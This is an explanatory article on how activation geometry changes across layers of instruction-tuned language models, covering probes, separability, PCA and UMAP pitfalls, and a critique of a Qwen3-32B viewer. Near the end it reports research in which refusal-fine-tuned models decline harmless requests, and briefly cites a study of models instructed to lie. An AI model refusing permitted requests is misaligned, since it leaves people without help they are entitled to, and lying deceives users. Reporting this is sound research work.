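# How activation geometry changes from layer to layer in instruction-tuned language models, and what it shows about where concepts emerge

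## Layers, activations and what it means for a concept to emerge

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It processes the text in stages called *layers*, and a small modern model has about thirty of them. At each layer, the model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers called an *activation*, which can be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Activation geometry is the study of how these points are arranged, including which ones cluster, and how the arrangement changes from one layer to the next.

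Researchers usually compare activations from two sets of prompts, such as true and false statements, or harmful and harmless requests. The two sets of activations often overlap in the first layers and separate some layers later. Whether this shows that the concept "emerges" at the layer where they separate depends on which position in the prompt the activations came from, how the researcher measured the separation, and which of at least three different claims "emerges" stands for.

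### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all the models in this field are decoder-only transformers. A program first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then replaces each token with a vector, called its *embedding*, from a fixed table. In LLaMA-7B, one of two models plotted in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (ICLR Blogposts), this vector has 4,096 entries and stays that size through all 32 layers.

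Each layer contains two modules. The attention module computes, for every token, a weighted mixture of information from that token and the tokens before it, so it moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on each token's vector separately. Neither module replaces the vector. Each one computes an update, and the model adds the update to the vector already there. The running total is the *residual stream*, a view of the transformer that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) formalised in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If h(0) is the embedding of a token, and a(i) and m(i) are the attention and MLP updates of layer i, the activation after layer l is

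h(l) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(l) + m(l)

The sum is exact, although its terms depend on one another because each module computes its update from the current stream. Whatever layer 5 adds stays in the stream unless later updates cancel it, so a distinction visible at layer 25 may have been added at layer 5. The gap between the average activations of two groups of prompts at layer l equals their gap at layer 0 plus the gaps between their average updates up to layer l, so a researcher can trace which modules built up a separation.

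In most current models, a normalisation step rescales the stream's vector before each module, so a component of fixed length makes up a smaller share of the module's input as the rest of the stream grows. After the last layer, the model applies a final normalisation, and a matrix called the unembedding converts the result into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities of the next token. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

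A *base model* is trained only to predict text, and may well continue a question with more questions. Developers train it further on example conversations and judgements of its answers to produce an *instruction-tuned model*, which follows instructions and refuses some requests. This further training does not change the number of layers or their width, so researchers can compare the two models layer by layer.

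Chat software wraps the user's message in a *chat template*, fixed tokens that mark where the message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Every prompt therefore ends in the same few tokens, whatever the user wrote. Most studies measure activations at the last of these tokens. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can depend on the entire prompt. The model also computes the first token of its answer from that position.

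This choice affects every plot against layer number. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, but LLaMA introduces position in the attention module (ICLR Blogposts). In LLaMA-style models, the last template token therefore has the same h(0) for every prompt. No measurement of that token at layer 0 can distinguish two groups of prompts, and all later differences must come in through attention. Even if a word like "poison" is readable at its own position from the start, the profile at the last token will begin at chance and rise. Part of that rise reflects only the arrival of information from elsewhere in the prompt.

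### Probes, directions and scores

Two groups of activations are *linearly separable* if a hyperplane, or flat boundary, separates them. This means there is a vector w and a number b such that w·h + b is positive for every activation h in one group and negative for every h in the other. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, and researchers fit its w and b to labelled examples without changing the model's weights. A *layer profile* is a plot of probe accuracy against layer number, with a new probe fitted at each layer.

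Computing the *difference-in-means direction* takes less work than training a probe. The researcher averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other. Northeastern University's *Week 4*, a course page on representation geometry, teaches the method using puns. Students record the activation at the final token of 20 to 30 puns and as many ordinary sentences, compute the direction at several layers, and score new sentences by their dot product with it. The method ignores how widely each group's activations spread around their average. A trained probe can give less weight to noisy directions, so it often classifies better, but the same flexibility lets it overfit the sample.

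Both methods give each prompt a score, and *AUROC* measures how well the scores separate positive examples from negative ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC requires no threshold and does not depend on the scale of the activations, which is useful when that scale changes from layer to layer. However, it saturates at 1 once every positive example scores above every negative one, so it cannot show whether the groups move further apart.

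Layer-wise probing is about ten years old. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. The paper probed image classifiers. In ResNet-50, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block probed, dropping at nearly every step. Two groups working on language introduced the same idea independently that year, as *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) recounts. The best-known result on depth is from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which probed BERT, an early transformer that encodes text, on eight labelling tasks. It found that information emerged in a consistent order: parts of speech first, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then who did what to whom,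 and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. This order held only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the probes labelled Toronto a city in the early layers and a team in later ones, after the label for its role in the sentence had settled.

Alain and Bengio found that probes worked better on later layers, even though a layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and so cannot add information about the input. They explained that depth changes the form of the information, and compared a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information as the picture, but a person could not quickly spot the lion in them. On this account, a concept that "appears" at layer 12 was already in the input and has become linearly readable. In a transformer, the argument applies to all the tokens of a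 layer together. The vector of a single token can gain information because attention brings it in from other positions, so a profile taken at the last token reflects both this transfer and changes in the form of the information.

### Why separating the training examples proves nothing

Suppose a researcher has 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and finds a hyperplane that separates the two groups' activations at layer 10 without error. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, such a hyperplane would almost certainly exist even if the prompts were labeled at random.

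The reason is a counting result that Cover (1964) set out in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. Take n points in d dimensions and assume that they lie in *general position*, which for hyperplanes through the origin means that any d of the vectors are linearly independent. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the points with two labels. The number of labellings that such a hyperplane can produce is

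C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. For every split of the old points, the new point can go on at least one side. It can go on either side exactly when some hyperplane that makes the split passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of that hyperplane then puts the point on one side or the other. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(n, d−1) of the old splits allow both sides, and C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1). Applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above.

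When n is no larger than d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and comes to 2ⁿ, so a hyperplane can produce every labelling. A probe's offset b is equivalent to appending a constant 1 to each vector, which raises the limit to d + 1 points. In two dimensions, a straight line can separate three points under all 8 labellings if they do not lie on one line, but it can separate four points under only 14 of 16. At width 4,096 the limit is 4,097 points, far above the 200 prompts. Somewhat above the limit, a random labelling is still likely to be separable, but this is no longer guaranteed. Cover put the capacity of a linear classifier at two points per adjustable weight, so with 8,194 prompts half of all random labellings would still be separable. *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021) describes how abruptly separability changes at that ratio when there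 are many dimensions.

Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, argue that general position usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, and they show that the capacity then follows the number of dimensions the data span. If the activations of 200 prompts spanned only 50 dimensions, a probe could fit few random labellings of them. Prompts written from one template may come closer to this case than varied ones. But small differences in wording can leave small differences in many directions, and an unrestricted probe can use differences of any size. It is therefore safest not to treat perfect separation of the training examples as evidence of a concept.

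Difference-in-means directions share the problem, even though they aren't fitted. Suppose 200 activations each have 4,096 entries of independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and are split at random into two groups of 100. Because each activation contributes to its own group's average, its dot product with the difference of the averages is shifted by about 4,096/100, or 41, towards its own group's side, with a standard deviation of about 9. A plot of these projections would show two clean clusters with centers 82 units apart, although the data has no structure. New activations from the same source would form a single cluster around zero.

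The remedy is *held-out testing*, in which the researcher fits the probe or direction on some prompts and scores it on others. Cover's report shows that when there are no more training points than dimensions, any new point in general position can fall on either side, depending on which separating hyperplane is chosen, so the training examples alone don't determine its label. Cover assumed random labels and explicitly excluded cases where points cluster by category. If a probe still does well on new prompts, that is evidence of some such clustering.

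### Control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out prompts does not show which property separates the groups. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, or mention weapons more often, a probe can score well on new prompts from the same dataset even if the activations do not represent harmfulness. Hewitt and Liang devised *control tasks* to address the related problem that a probe may learn a task itself from whatever information the activations contain.

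Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on the control only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's *selectivity*. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, a linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Its higher control accuracy shows that it could have memorised most of its part-of-speech answers, even though the two probes were about equally accurate on that task.

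The comparison between layers is more worrying for layer profiles, because the better layer for parts of speech depends on whether the probe is judged by accuracy or selectivity. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% on ELMo's first layer to 96.6% on its second, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 points to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to pick out in the first layer, which is closer to the embedding, and that the probe relies on it there.

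*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word like "love" the same label everywhere, although in real sentences it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. It argues that the control therefore rewards pure memorising and hardly resembles the task it is paired with. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on a control of this kind, which suggested it was the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. It attributes this to control accuracy depending on what the activations contain as well as on the probe. Selectivity is therefore hard to interpret as an absolute figure, but it remains useful as a warning that a difference between two layers may have a mundane cause.

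With one activation per prompt, the simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the prompts and repeat the whole procedure. Held-out AUROC should then fall to about 0.5. If it does not, information is leaking from the training prompts into the test. A stricter control gives all prompts with the same topic or template the same arbitrary label. If a probe can recover those labels on new prompts, it could have recovered the real ones from topic or template too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies both ideas to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions in the chain succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control assigns a fixed random label to each position,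 and another shuffles the real labels within a position. At the layers studied, probes trained on the real labels outperformed those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The concept emerges at layer n" can mean that the concept is *readable* there. A probe or a difference-in-means direction can then recover it from that layer's activations but, if "emerges" is taken strictly, not from any earlier layer's. Testing this requires comparing a held-out score with a control and with the same score at earlier layers. Even then, the layer depends on the readout. Tenney and colleagues measured depth in the 24-layer version of BERT in two ways. When they gave a probe layers 0 to l and increased l one layer at a time, the largest gains on many tasks came within layers 1 to 7. When they gave the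 probe all the layers at once, it concentrated its weight on layers 9 to 20. They attributed the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. An *onset layer*, the first at which a score passes some threshold, also depends on the threshold and on the share of easy examples in the test.

The sentence can also mean that the concept is *prominent* at layer n, so that it accounts for much of the variation among the activations. Prominence is measured by the share of the total variance that lies between the two groups. A concept can be perfectly readable and still account for almost none of the variance. Suppose the averages of two equally large groups lie 2 units apart, and within each group the activations scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of 4,096 independent directions. Along the line between the averages, the groups are ten standard deviations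 apart, and AUROC is practically 1. The variance between the groups is 1 and the scatter within them adds up to about 164, so the concept makes up about 0.6% of the total. If two further directions, say prompt length and topic, have a variance of 4 each, a two-dimensional PCA plot, which shows the directions of greatest variance, would display length and topic, and the two groups would overlap. ICLR Blogposts warns more generally that PCA treats variance as meaningful structure. A concept that becomes visible in such a plot at layer 20 may already have been readable at layer 8. Its variance may have grown since then, or the competing variation may have shrunk.

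Finally, saying that a concept emerges at layer n can mean that the concept is *used* from there on, so that later layers compute something from it that changes the output. Neither probes nor plots can establish this. The identity of an early word, for example, may persist in the residual stream for thirty layers simply because no later update cancels it. Tenney and colleagues noted of their own method that the presence of a pattern does not show how the model uses it. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list what one may conclude from the presence of information among the questions that need care. Evidence of use requires an intervention. The researcher adds a vector to the activations at layer n, removes a component, or swaps in the activation from another prompt, and checks whether the answer changes more than it does after an equally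 large change in a random direction. Because the residual stream carries a vector added at layer n to every later layer, a changed answer shows that something after n responds to the vector, but not which layer does or whether the model would have put the vector there by itself.

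## Drawing and animating activations across layers, with Qwen3-32B as the example

To see how a distinction develops across layers, researchers usually choose two sets of prompts that differ in that distinction, record one activation per prompt at each layer, project the activations onto two axes, and draw one scatter plot per layer. Shown in order, the plots form an animation. The choices made at each step can make the same two groups appear to separate early, late or not at all.

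The *Activation Space Viewer*, a personal project hosted on GitHub, applies this procedure to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. As the user moves a slider through ten recorded points in the model, 700 dots in two colours change position. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, generated the viewer, its data pipeline and its commentary. According to a note on the page, the activations and probe results are real model outputs, but the code and interpretation should be treated with caution.

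### Choosing the prompts and recording the activations

The viewer compares answers based on two theories of rational choice. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) rates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent performs it. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only what the act causes. They give different answers to Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box. If it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000, it has left the closed box empty. You can expect $990,000 given that you take only the closed box and $11,000 given that you take both, so EDT recommends taking only the closed box. CDT recommends taking both, because the closed box's contents are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way.

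The project uses 350 prompts from 70 scenarios. Some scenarios are versions of Newcomb's problem, and others have the same structure in a different setting, such as a medical choice or an employer's evaluation. In the control scenarios, such as the Ultimatum Game, the two theories agree. Each prompt comes with two prewritten answers, one in the style of each theory. The project runs the model once with each answer, placed after the prompt as though the assistant had written it. The *Activation Projection Explainer*, the viewer's mathematical guide, states that the model never answers freely. The activations can therefore show that Qwen3-32B processes the two texts differently, but not which theory its own answers would follow.

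At the last token of each answer, the project records a vector of 5,120 numbers at layers 0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 56 and 63, and again after the final normalisation. The model's weights are rounded to 4 bits to save memory, and it runs in non-thinking mode, so it writes out no reasoning before an answer. Each of these ten points yields 700 vectors, 350 for each theory.

The ICLR Blogposts study of GPT-2 and LLaMA records at different places, capturing six vectors per token in every layer, three for the attention module and three for the MLP. For each module, it records the normalised input, the update that the module computes, and the residual stream after the update is added. In the middle layers, the attention updates occupied a different region of the plots from the MLP updates, so a plot that mixed them would show two clusters unrelated to the prompts.

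*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) records the residual stream twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP, which gives 64 points for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) averages the activations of all the tokens in a prompt instead of using only the last token's. This average includes words that are already readable at their own positions at layer 0, so a layer profile can start above chance.

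### How PCA can hide a perfect separation

In its first mode, the viewer draws the 700 vectors of one layer with PCA. It subtracts their average from each vector and computes the covariance matrix, which describes how much each of the 5,120 entries varies and how the entries vary together. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, v₁, is the direction of greatest variance. The eigenvector with the second-largest, v₂, is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to v₁. If x is a prompt's vector after the subtraction, the prompt's dot is at (x·v₁, x·v₂). Each axis's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. If the two shares are 15% and 8%, the plot shows 23% of the variance.

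PCA does not use the labels, so it can miss the distinction the researcher cares about. Suppose each activation has only three entries. The first averages 1 for EDT answers and −1 for CDT answers, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The other two are unrelated to the theories and have a standard deviation of 10. The three variances are 1.04, 100 and 100, so the first entry accounts for about 0.5% of the total. The PCA plane lies very close to the plane of the other two entries, and the dots form one round cloud with the colours mixed. The two groups would be ten standard deviations apart if plotted on the first entry alone.

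The viewer's second mode puts the class distinction on the horizontal axis. It computes the difference-in-means direction δ, from the average CDT activation to the average EDT activation, and scales it to unit length. A dot's horizontal coordinate p is the dot product of its centred vector with this unit vector. The viewer then subtracts each vector's component along δ and applies PCA to what remains. The first principal component becomes the vertical axis, which is therefore perpendicular to the class direction and often reflects the content of the scenario.

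In the toy example, the class direction separates the groups cleanly only if the prompts are well matched. With 350 unrelated activations in each group, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.76 on each of the wide entries by chance. This would tilt δ away from the first entry enough that the projections have a spread of about 4.7 around group averages only 2.3 apart. The groups would overlap heavily, although a trained probe could still separate them. If each EDT answer has a partner with the same values on the wide entries, those differences cancel and δ points along the first entry. This is a good reason to give both answers to the same prompt. Pairing removes variation that the two answers share, such as the topic, but not differences in their wording or length.

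The second mode is also biased towards showing separation, because the viewer computes the direction from the same 700 vectors it displays. Even random groups can separate this way, so the gap on the screen is not evidence by itself, and the viewer's held-out probe accuracy is a better guide.

### One set of axes for each layer, or one for all

Animating activations also requires deciding whether to keep the same axes in every frame. Fitting a separate PCA to each layer gives each frame the axes along which its own data varies most. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this method for three instruction-tuned models. The experiment injects each of 100 concepts at one of ten positions in a prompt and records the final token's activation to see whether it reveals the position. The plots show the layers around a transition, which a clustering analysis places at layer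 24 in Qwen3-4B, 17 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 29 in Gemma-3-12B. Each dot is an average over 30 versions of the prompt. If random differences between the versions are independent, averaging reduces their spread by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, so the clusters look tighter than individual runs would.

With a separate fit at each layer, a dot can move from left to right between frames even if the activation hasn't changed, because the horizontal axis now represents a different direction. Pandey and colleagues avoid this by fitting a PCA with 50 components to layer 0 and using it unchanged at every later layer. They argue that the paths then reflect real distances and not the rescaling of each new fit. This holds only for the part of each distance that lies within those 50 directions, so the plot cannot show a distinction that appears outside them at a later layer. The method also depends on averaging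 over tokens, because the last token of a chat template has the same layer-0 vector for every prompt, which would leave no variance to fit. None of this affects their numerical results, which they compute in the full space.

A PCA fitted to all layers together is a compromise among them. Fernando and Guitchounts fitted a single PCA to the activations of 1,000 text passages at all 64 recorded points, and the average activation followed a curved path through the plane. The paths also curved when they used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each vector to two numbers and reconstruct it from them.

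*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents *FlowLens*, a tool that applies PCA to all layers or to a chosen window of them. The paper describes the data in two incompatible ways. In one passage, each row of the table is the activation of one prompt at one layer. In another, each row joins a prompt's activations at all layers into one long vector, which would give each prompt a single dot and no path. The published plots follow the first description. On TruthfulQA, a set of general questions, the activations of three Llama chat models formed smooth curves, with the dots in layer order and spreading outwards.

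The class direction raises the same problem, so the viewer computes a new δ for each layer. If it used the δ from layer 40 everywhere, the groups might overlap at layer 16 only because the model encodes the distinction in a different direction there. Recomputing δ means that the EDT average always lies to the right of the CDT average, by exactly the length of δ. The plot can therefore never show the two groups changing places, although this does happen. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that the direction from false to true statements turns across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the prompt instructs the model to lie. They measured the turn against the direction for an honest prompt, in the full space, so it does not depend on a projection.

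### UMAP

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) links each vector to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then computes a two-dimensional layout that keeps linked vectors close together, without using straight axes. An older method, t-SNE, has a similar aim. Both can show clusters and curved shapes that two principal components miss.

In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies models doing arithmetic, the first two principal components held 9.76% and 8.22% of the variance, and the PCA plot showed only broad clusters for the digits. UMAP and t-SNE also showed finer strands within the clusters, related to carrying. The paper treats PCA's failure to show the strands as a sign that the structure is non-linear. But the low share of variance doesn't imply this, because PCA also failed to show the separation in the toy example, which is perfectly linear. The strands might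 be visible on a later principal component, such as the third or tenth.

UMAP positions are harder to interpret than PCA positions. In the ICLR Blogposts study, three of six runs on LLaMA activations had a few distant outliers that squeezed the other dots together, in one case severely. The researchers traced one outlier to a full stop in a recipe and others to vertical bars used as formatting in another text. UMAP drew these outliers almost on top of one another, although the full stop's vector was nearly at right angles to one of the others (cosine similarity of about 0.08). The difference between attention and MLP updates appeared in every run, so the study's main pattern does not depend on the outliers.

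Animating UMAP or t-SNE plots adds a further problem, because each dot's position depends on all the others. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) demonstrated this in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, using a small classifier of handwritten digits as it trained. The classifier learned to recognise the digit 1 at epoch 14 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and the digit 7 at epoch 21. In a fixed linear projection, the dots for each digit visibly moved when the classifier learned to recognise it. In the UMAP and t-SNE plots, nearly all the dots moved, and the layouts kept changing after epoch 30 even though the network was stabilising. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger still recommend non-linear methods for finding clusters, but prefer linear ones when the geometry matters.

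### Growing vectors

Activations tend to become longer with depth. Liu and colleagues report an average length of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31, or about 16% growth per layer. They attribute the figures to LLaMA-3.2-1B, but that model has only 16 layers, so either the model or the layer number must be wrong. The ICLR Blogposts study found the same general trend in GPT-2 and LLaMA, with a jump in the last block and a drop after the final normalisation.

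The growth follows from the way each module adds its update f to the stream r. The new squared length is

||r + f||² = ||r||² + 2 r·f + ||f||²

If every update is a quarter as long as the stream, the stream grows in length by about 3% at each step when the updates are at right angles to it, and by 25% when they point the same way. In either case the growth compounds over the layers.

A vector 100 times as long as another contributes 10,000 times as much to the sum of squares, so in a PCA over all layers the last layers determine the axes and the early layers shrink to a small patch. The smooth, outward-spreading curves of FlowLens would be expected from growing vectors alone, since neighbouring layers also share most of their running total. Liu and colleagues tested the tool's stability on 450 prompts, with and without a final question mark, and found a correlation above 0.98 between the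 first-component projections at every layer. But if the first component mainly tracks vector length, we can learn little from that result about the prompts' content.

One remedy is to scale every vector to length 1 before fitting, so that only direction counts. The ICLR Blogposts study does this for its plots of all layers, because the long vectors of the later layers would otherwise hide everything else. It still found an orderly progression from layer to layer in both models, which shows that the direction of the activations also changes with depth. Length can also mislead within a single layer. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) fits a separate PCA at four layers of Gemma 3 4B. At layer 12, it checks whether the first component correlates with vector length and repeats the PCA on unit-length vectors. Any clusters that disappear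 in the repeated plot were due to length.

In the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first token's vector is far longer than the others. LLaMA normally places a special marker at the start of a text, but the ICLR Blogposts study found that almost any token in LLaMA's vocabulary has a very long vector when it comes first. The vector becomes long after a few layers and shrinks again near the end. A few such vectors can dominate a PCA, so the study often leaves out the first position. Plots that use only the last token of a longer prompt, like those in the Qwen3-32B viewer, avoid this problem.

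### Why frames jump, and how to align them

With a separate PCA for each layer, the whole cloud sometimes flips or rotates between two frames. If v is a direction of greatest variance, so is −v, and the software may return either one. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can also rotate the axes within their plane or swap them. The Qwen3-32B viewer corrects flips of the first axis by reversing it whenever the EDT average falls on the left, but the second axis can still flip.

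The *orthogonal Procrustes* method aligns a frame with the one before it. Let B be the table of the dots' coordinates in the old frame, and A the table for the new frame, with the same prompts in the same order and both tables centred. The method finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises ||AR − B||, a measure of how far the dots end up from their old positions. Because R does not change any lengths,

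||AR − B||² = ||A||² + ||B||² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes AᵀB as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals the sum of the entries of Σ, each multiplied by the matching diagonal entry of VᵀRᵀU. That matrix is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when it is the identity matrix. This gives R = UVᵀ.

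For example, suppose four dots lie at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the first axis flips in the next frame, swapping the first two dots. Then AᵀB has −18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The SVD gives an R with −1 and 1 on its diagonal, and multiplying by R puts all four dots back. The method has to allow reflections here because no rotation can undo a single flipped axis.

Procrustes alignment within the plot cannot correct for a change in the plane itself. If prompt length is the second component at layer 16 but the third at layer 24, the layer 24 frame does not show it, and rotating the dots cannot restore it. Alignment can also remove a real effect. For example, aligning the honest and lying conditions of Yang and colleagues separately could rotate away the difference they report. Using a single R for both conditions preserves the angle between them within the plot,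 but the plot can no longer show which of the two directions moved.

Unstable components also affect numerical measures. Liu and colleagues use FlowLens to explain why models fine-tuned on refusals also decline harmless requests. As the share of safety examples in the training data rose from 0 to 40%, false refusals rose from 63% to 84%. Over the same range, the cosine similarity between the model's third principal direction and that of the model trained without safety examples fell from 1.0 to 0.85. A third component can turn just because its variance is close to that of the second or fourth, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the geometry as a whole changed. As a remedy, their abstract describes a training term that penalises the concentration of variance in a few components, but the formula rewards that concentration. Models trained with this term refused fewer harmless requests,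 which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that concentration causes the refusals.

Another approach to alignment uses the *Grand Tour*, which smoothly rotates the cloud of vectors in the full space and projects it onto the screen, so that every possible view eventually appears. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger adapted it to follow data through the layers of image classifiers. They first showed why reusing the same coordinates can fail. If a layer only multiplies every vector by −1, the arrangement of the points does not change, but an animation that slides each point from its old position to its new one sends them all through the origin. To avoid this, they decompose the layer's matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation (UΣVᵀ). Because the tour already rotates the data, they show only the stretch. In a classifier of clothing images, this made it easy to see that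 shoes had separated from the other items by layer 5.

That solution applies to layers that multiply their input by a matrix. A transformer layer instead adds updates to the residual stream, so fixed coordinates make more sense there than in those classifiers. The updates are also not linear functions of the stream. Width is also a practical obstacle, because in a random two-dimensional view of a 5,120-dimensional space, a distinction that holds 0.5% of the variance makes up only about 0.5% of the variance on screen. A researcher would first have to reduce the data to a few dimensions and choose how to do so.

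UMAP layouts need alignment even more than PCA plots. umap-learn's software guide, *How to use AlignedUMAP*, lists three methods. The first computes a separate layout for each dataset and then aligns them with Procrustes. The second starts each layout from the positions in the previous one. The third, which the guide recommends, computes all the layouts together, with a penalty for moving the same item too far between them. A stronger penalty makes the animation smoother but each layout less accurate. Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, use aligned layouts to compare layers within an image network and between different networks. Joint layouts can mislead readers about where a concept emerges, because the positions at one layer depend partly on the layers after it. A separation that begins at layer 24 can influence the picture at layer 16.

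### Frames between layers

Many animations add frames between the recorded layers so that the dots move smoothly. The umap-learn guide, for instance, draws a smooth curve through each item's position in ten layouts and renders 100 frames, 90 of them interpolated. In an animation across layers, interpolated frames do not show actual states of the model. The residual stream does have one real state between the outputs of two consecutive layers, after the attention update and before the MLP update, but it need not lie halfway between them. The Qwen3-32B data has wider gaps, such as the seven unrecorded layers between layers 16 and 24. Smooth motion across that gap would look like gradual separation even if a single layer had produced all of it.

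To test how a model responds to artificial activations, Fernando and Guitchounts laid a grid over their PCA plane, converted its points back into full activations and inserted these into Llama 3.1 8B at several layers. After insertions at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activations tended to return towards their usual path. After insertions at layers 0 and 31, they often ended up far from it. The test used only one short prompt, and the inserted vectors had average values in the remaining 4,094 directions, which is unlikely for a real text. They acknowledge that this may not be a realistic test of how a model responds to subtler changes.

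Researchers can also print the frames side by side instead of animating them. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger found no general agreement in the visualisation literature on which format works better, but side-by-side plots at least show clearly which layers the researcher recorded.

### Reading the Qwen3-32B viewer

For each recorded point, the viewer shows the accuracy of a linear probe on held-out examples and the centroid separation, which is the length of δ in the full space. The probe's accuracy is 100% from layer 40 onwards. The separation rises from 0.4 at layer 0 to about 145 at layer 63, then falls to 9.1 after the final normalisation.

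Accuracy is already above chance at layer 0, before the model has combined any information from different tokens. This is because the project records the activation at the last token of each supplied answer, and EDT and CDT answers often end in different tokens, so the probe can learn which final tokens are more common in each group. As the *Activation Projection Explainer* notes, the large gap between validation and test accuracy at this layer is a sign that the probe has fitted such coincidences. Answers that end in the same token have identical vectors at layer 0, so no probe could distinguish them there. Recording a fixed template token after the answer would remove this shortcut.

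The growing separation does not establish that the representation of the two theories becomes more robust, which is how the explainer interprets it. Doubling every activation would double the separation without changing the accuracy of a suitably rescaled probe. The separation grew about 360-fold, but the viewer's pages do not give the lengths of the vectors, so we cannot tell how much of the growth was specific to EDT and CDT. A better measure would divide the separation by the average length of the activations, or by the spread within each group.

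The problem occurs in reverse at the final normalisation, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The division gives every vector the same length, √5120, or about 72. The separation falls by a factor of 16, but the probe's accuracy remains high, so anyone judging by separation alone would wrongly conclude that most of the distinction had gone.

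The onset layer therefore depends on the measurement. With a threshold of 100% validation accuracy, the onset is somewhere from layer 33 to layer 40, because accuracy was recorded at layers 32 and 40 but not between them. A lower threshold would give an earlier onset, and the separation doesn't identify an onset layer. The 100% figure also depends on how the data was split. Each scenario has about five prompts, and if some are in the training set and others in the validation set, the probe may do well by recognising familiar material. The explainer also describes the probe as a logistic regression with its own learned weights, so the perfect score does not automatically apply to the class direction on the plot.

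A companion page, the *Layer Evolution Viewer*, shows the same projections in three other ways. The first is a heatmap with a row for each of the 70 scenarios and a column for each of the ten recorded points. Each cell's brightness shows the gap between that scenario's average EDT and CDT projections. The heatmap reveals scenarios that separate late, or in the opposite direction from the rest, which an overall average would hide.

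A ridgeline plot stacks one pair of density curves per layer, showing how the 350 projections in each group are distributed. It can show whether a few extreme prompts cause the separation or the whole group has shifted. But all layers share one horizontal scale. A gap of 0.4 is less than 0.3% of a gap of 145, so the two curves at layer 0 would seem to coincide even if a probe could separate the groups perfectly. Some of the apparent widening with depth again comes from the vectors growing longer.

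The trajectory view draws a line for each of the 700 answers from layer 0 to the final normalisation, and highlights the matching answer when the user points at one. This shows which answers are paired, which the ridgeline plot does not. If scenarios differ by 10 units and the two answers to each prompt differ by only 2, the ridgeline curves for the two groups overlap almost completely, but the EDT answer's line can still lie above the other answer's line in all 350 pairs. The page suggests looking for prompts that cross from one side to the other. Since the viewer computes a new direction at each layer, a line can cross because the activation changed or because the direction did.

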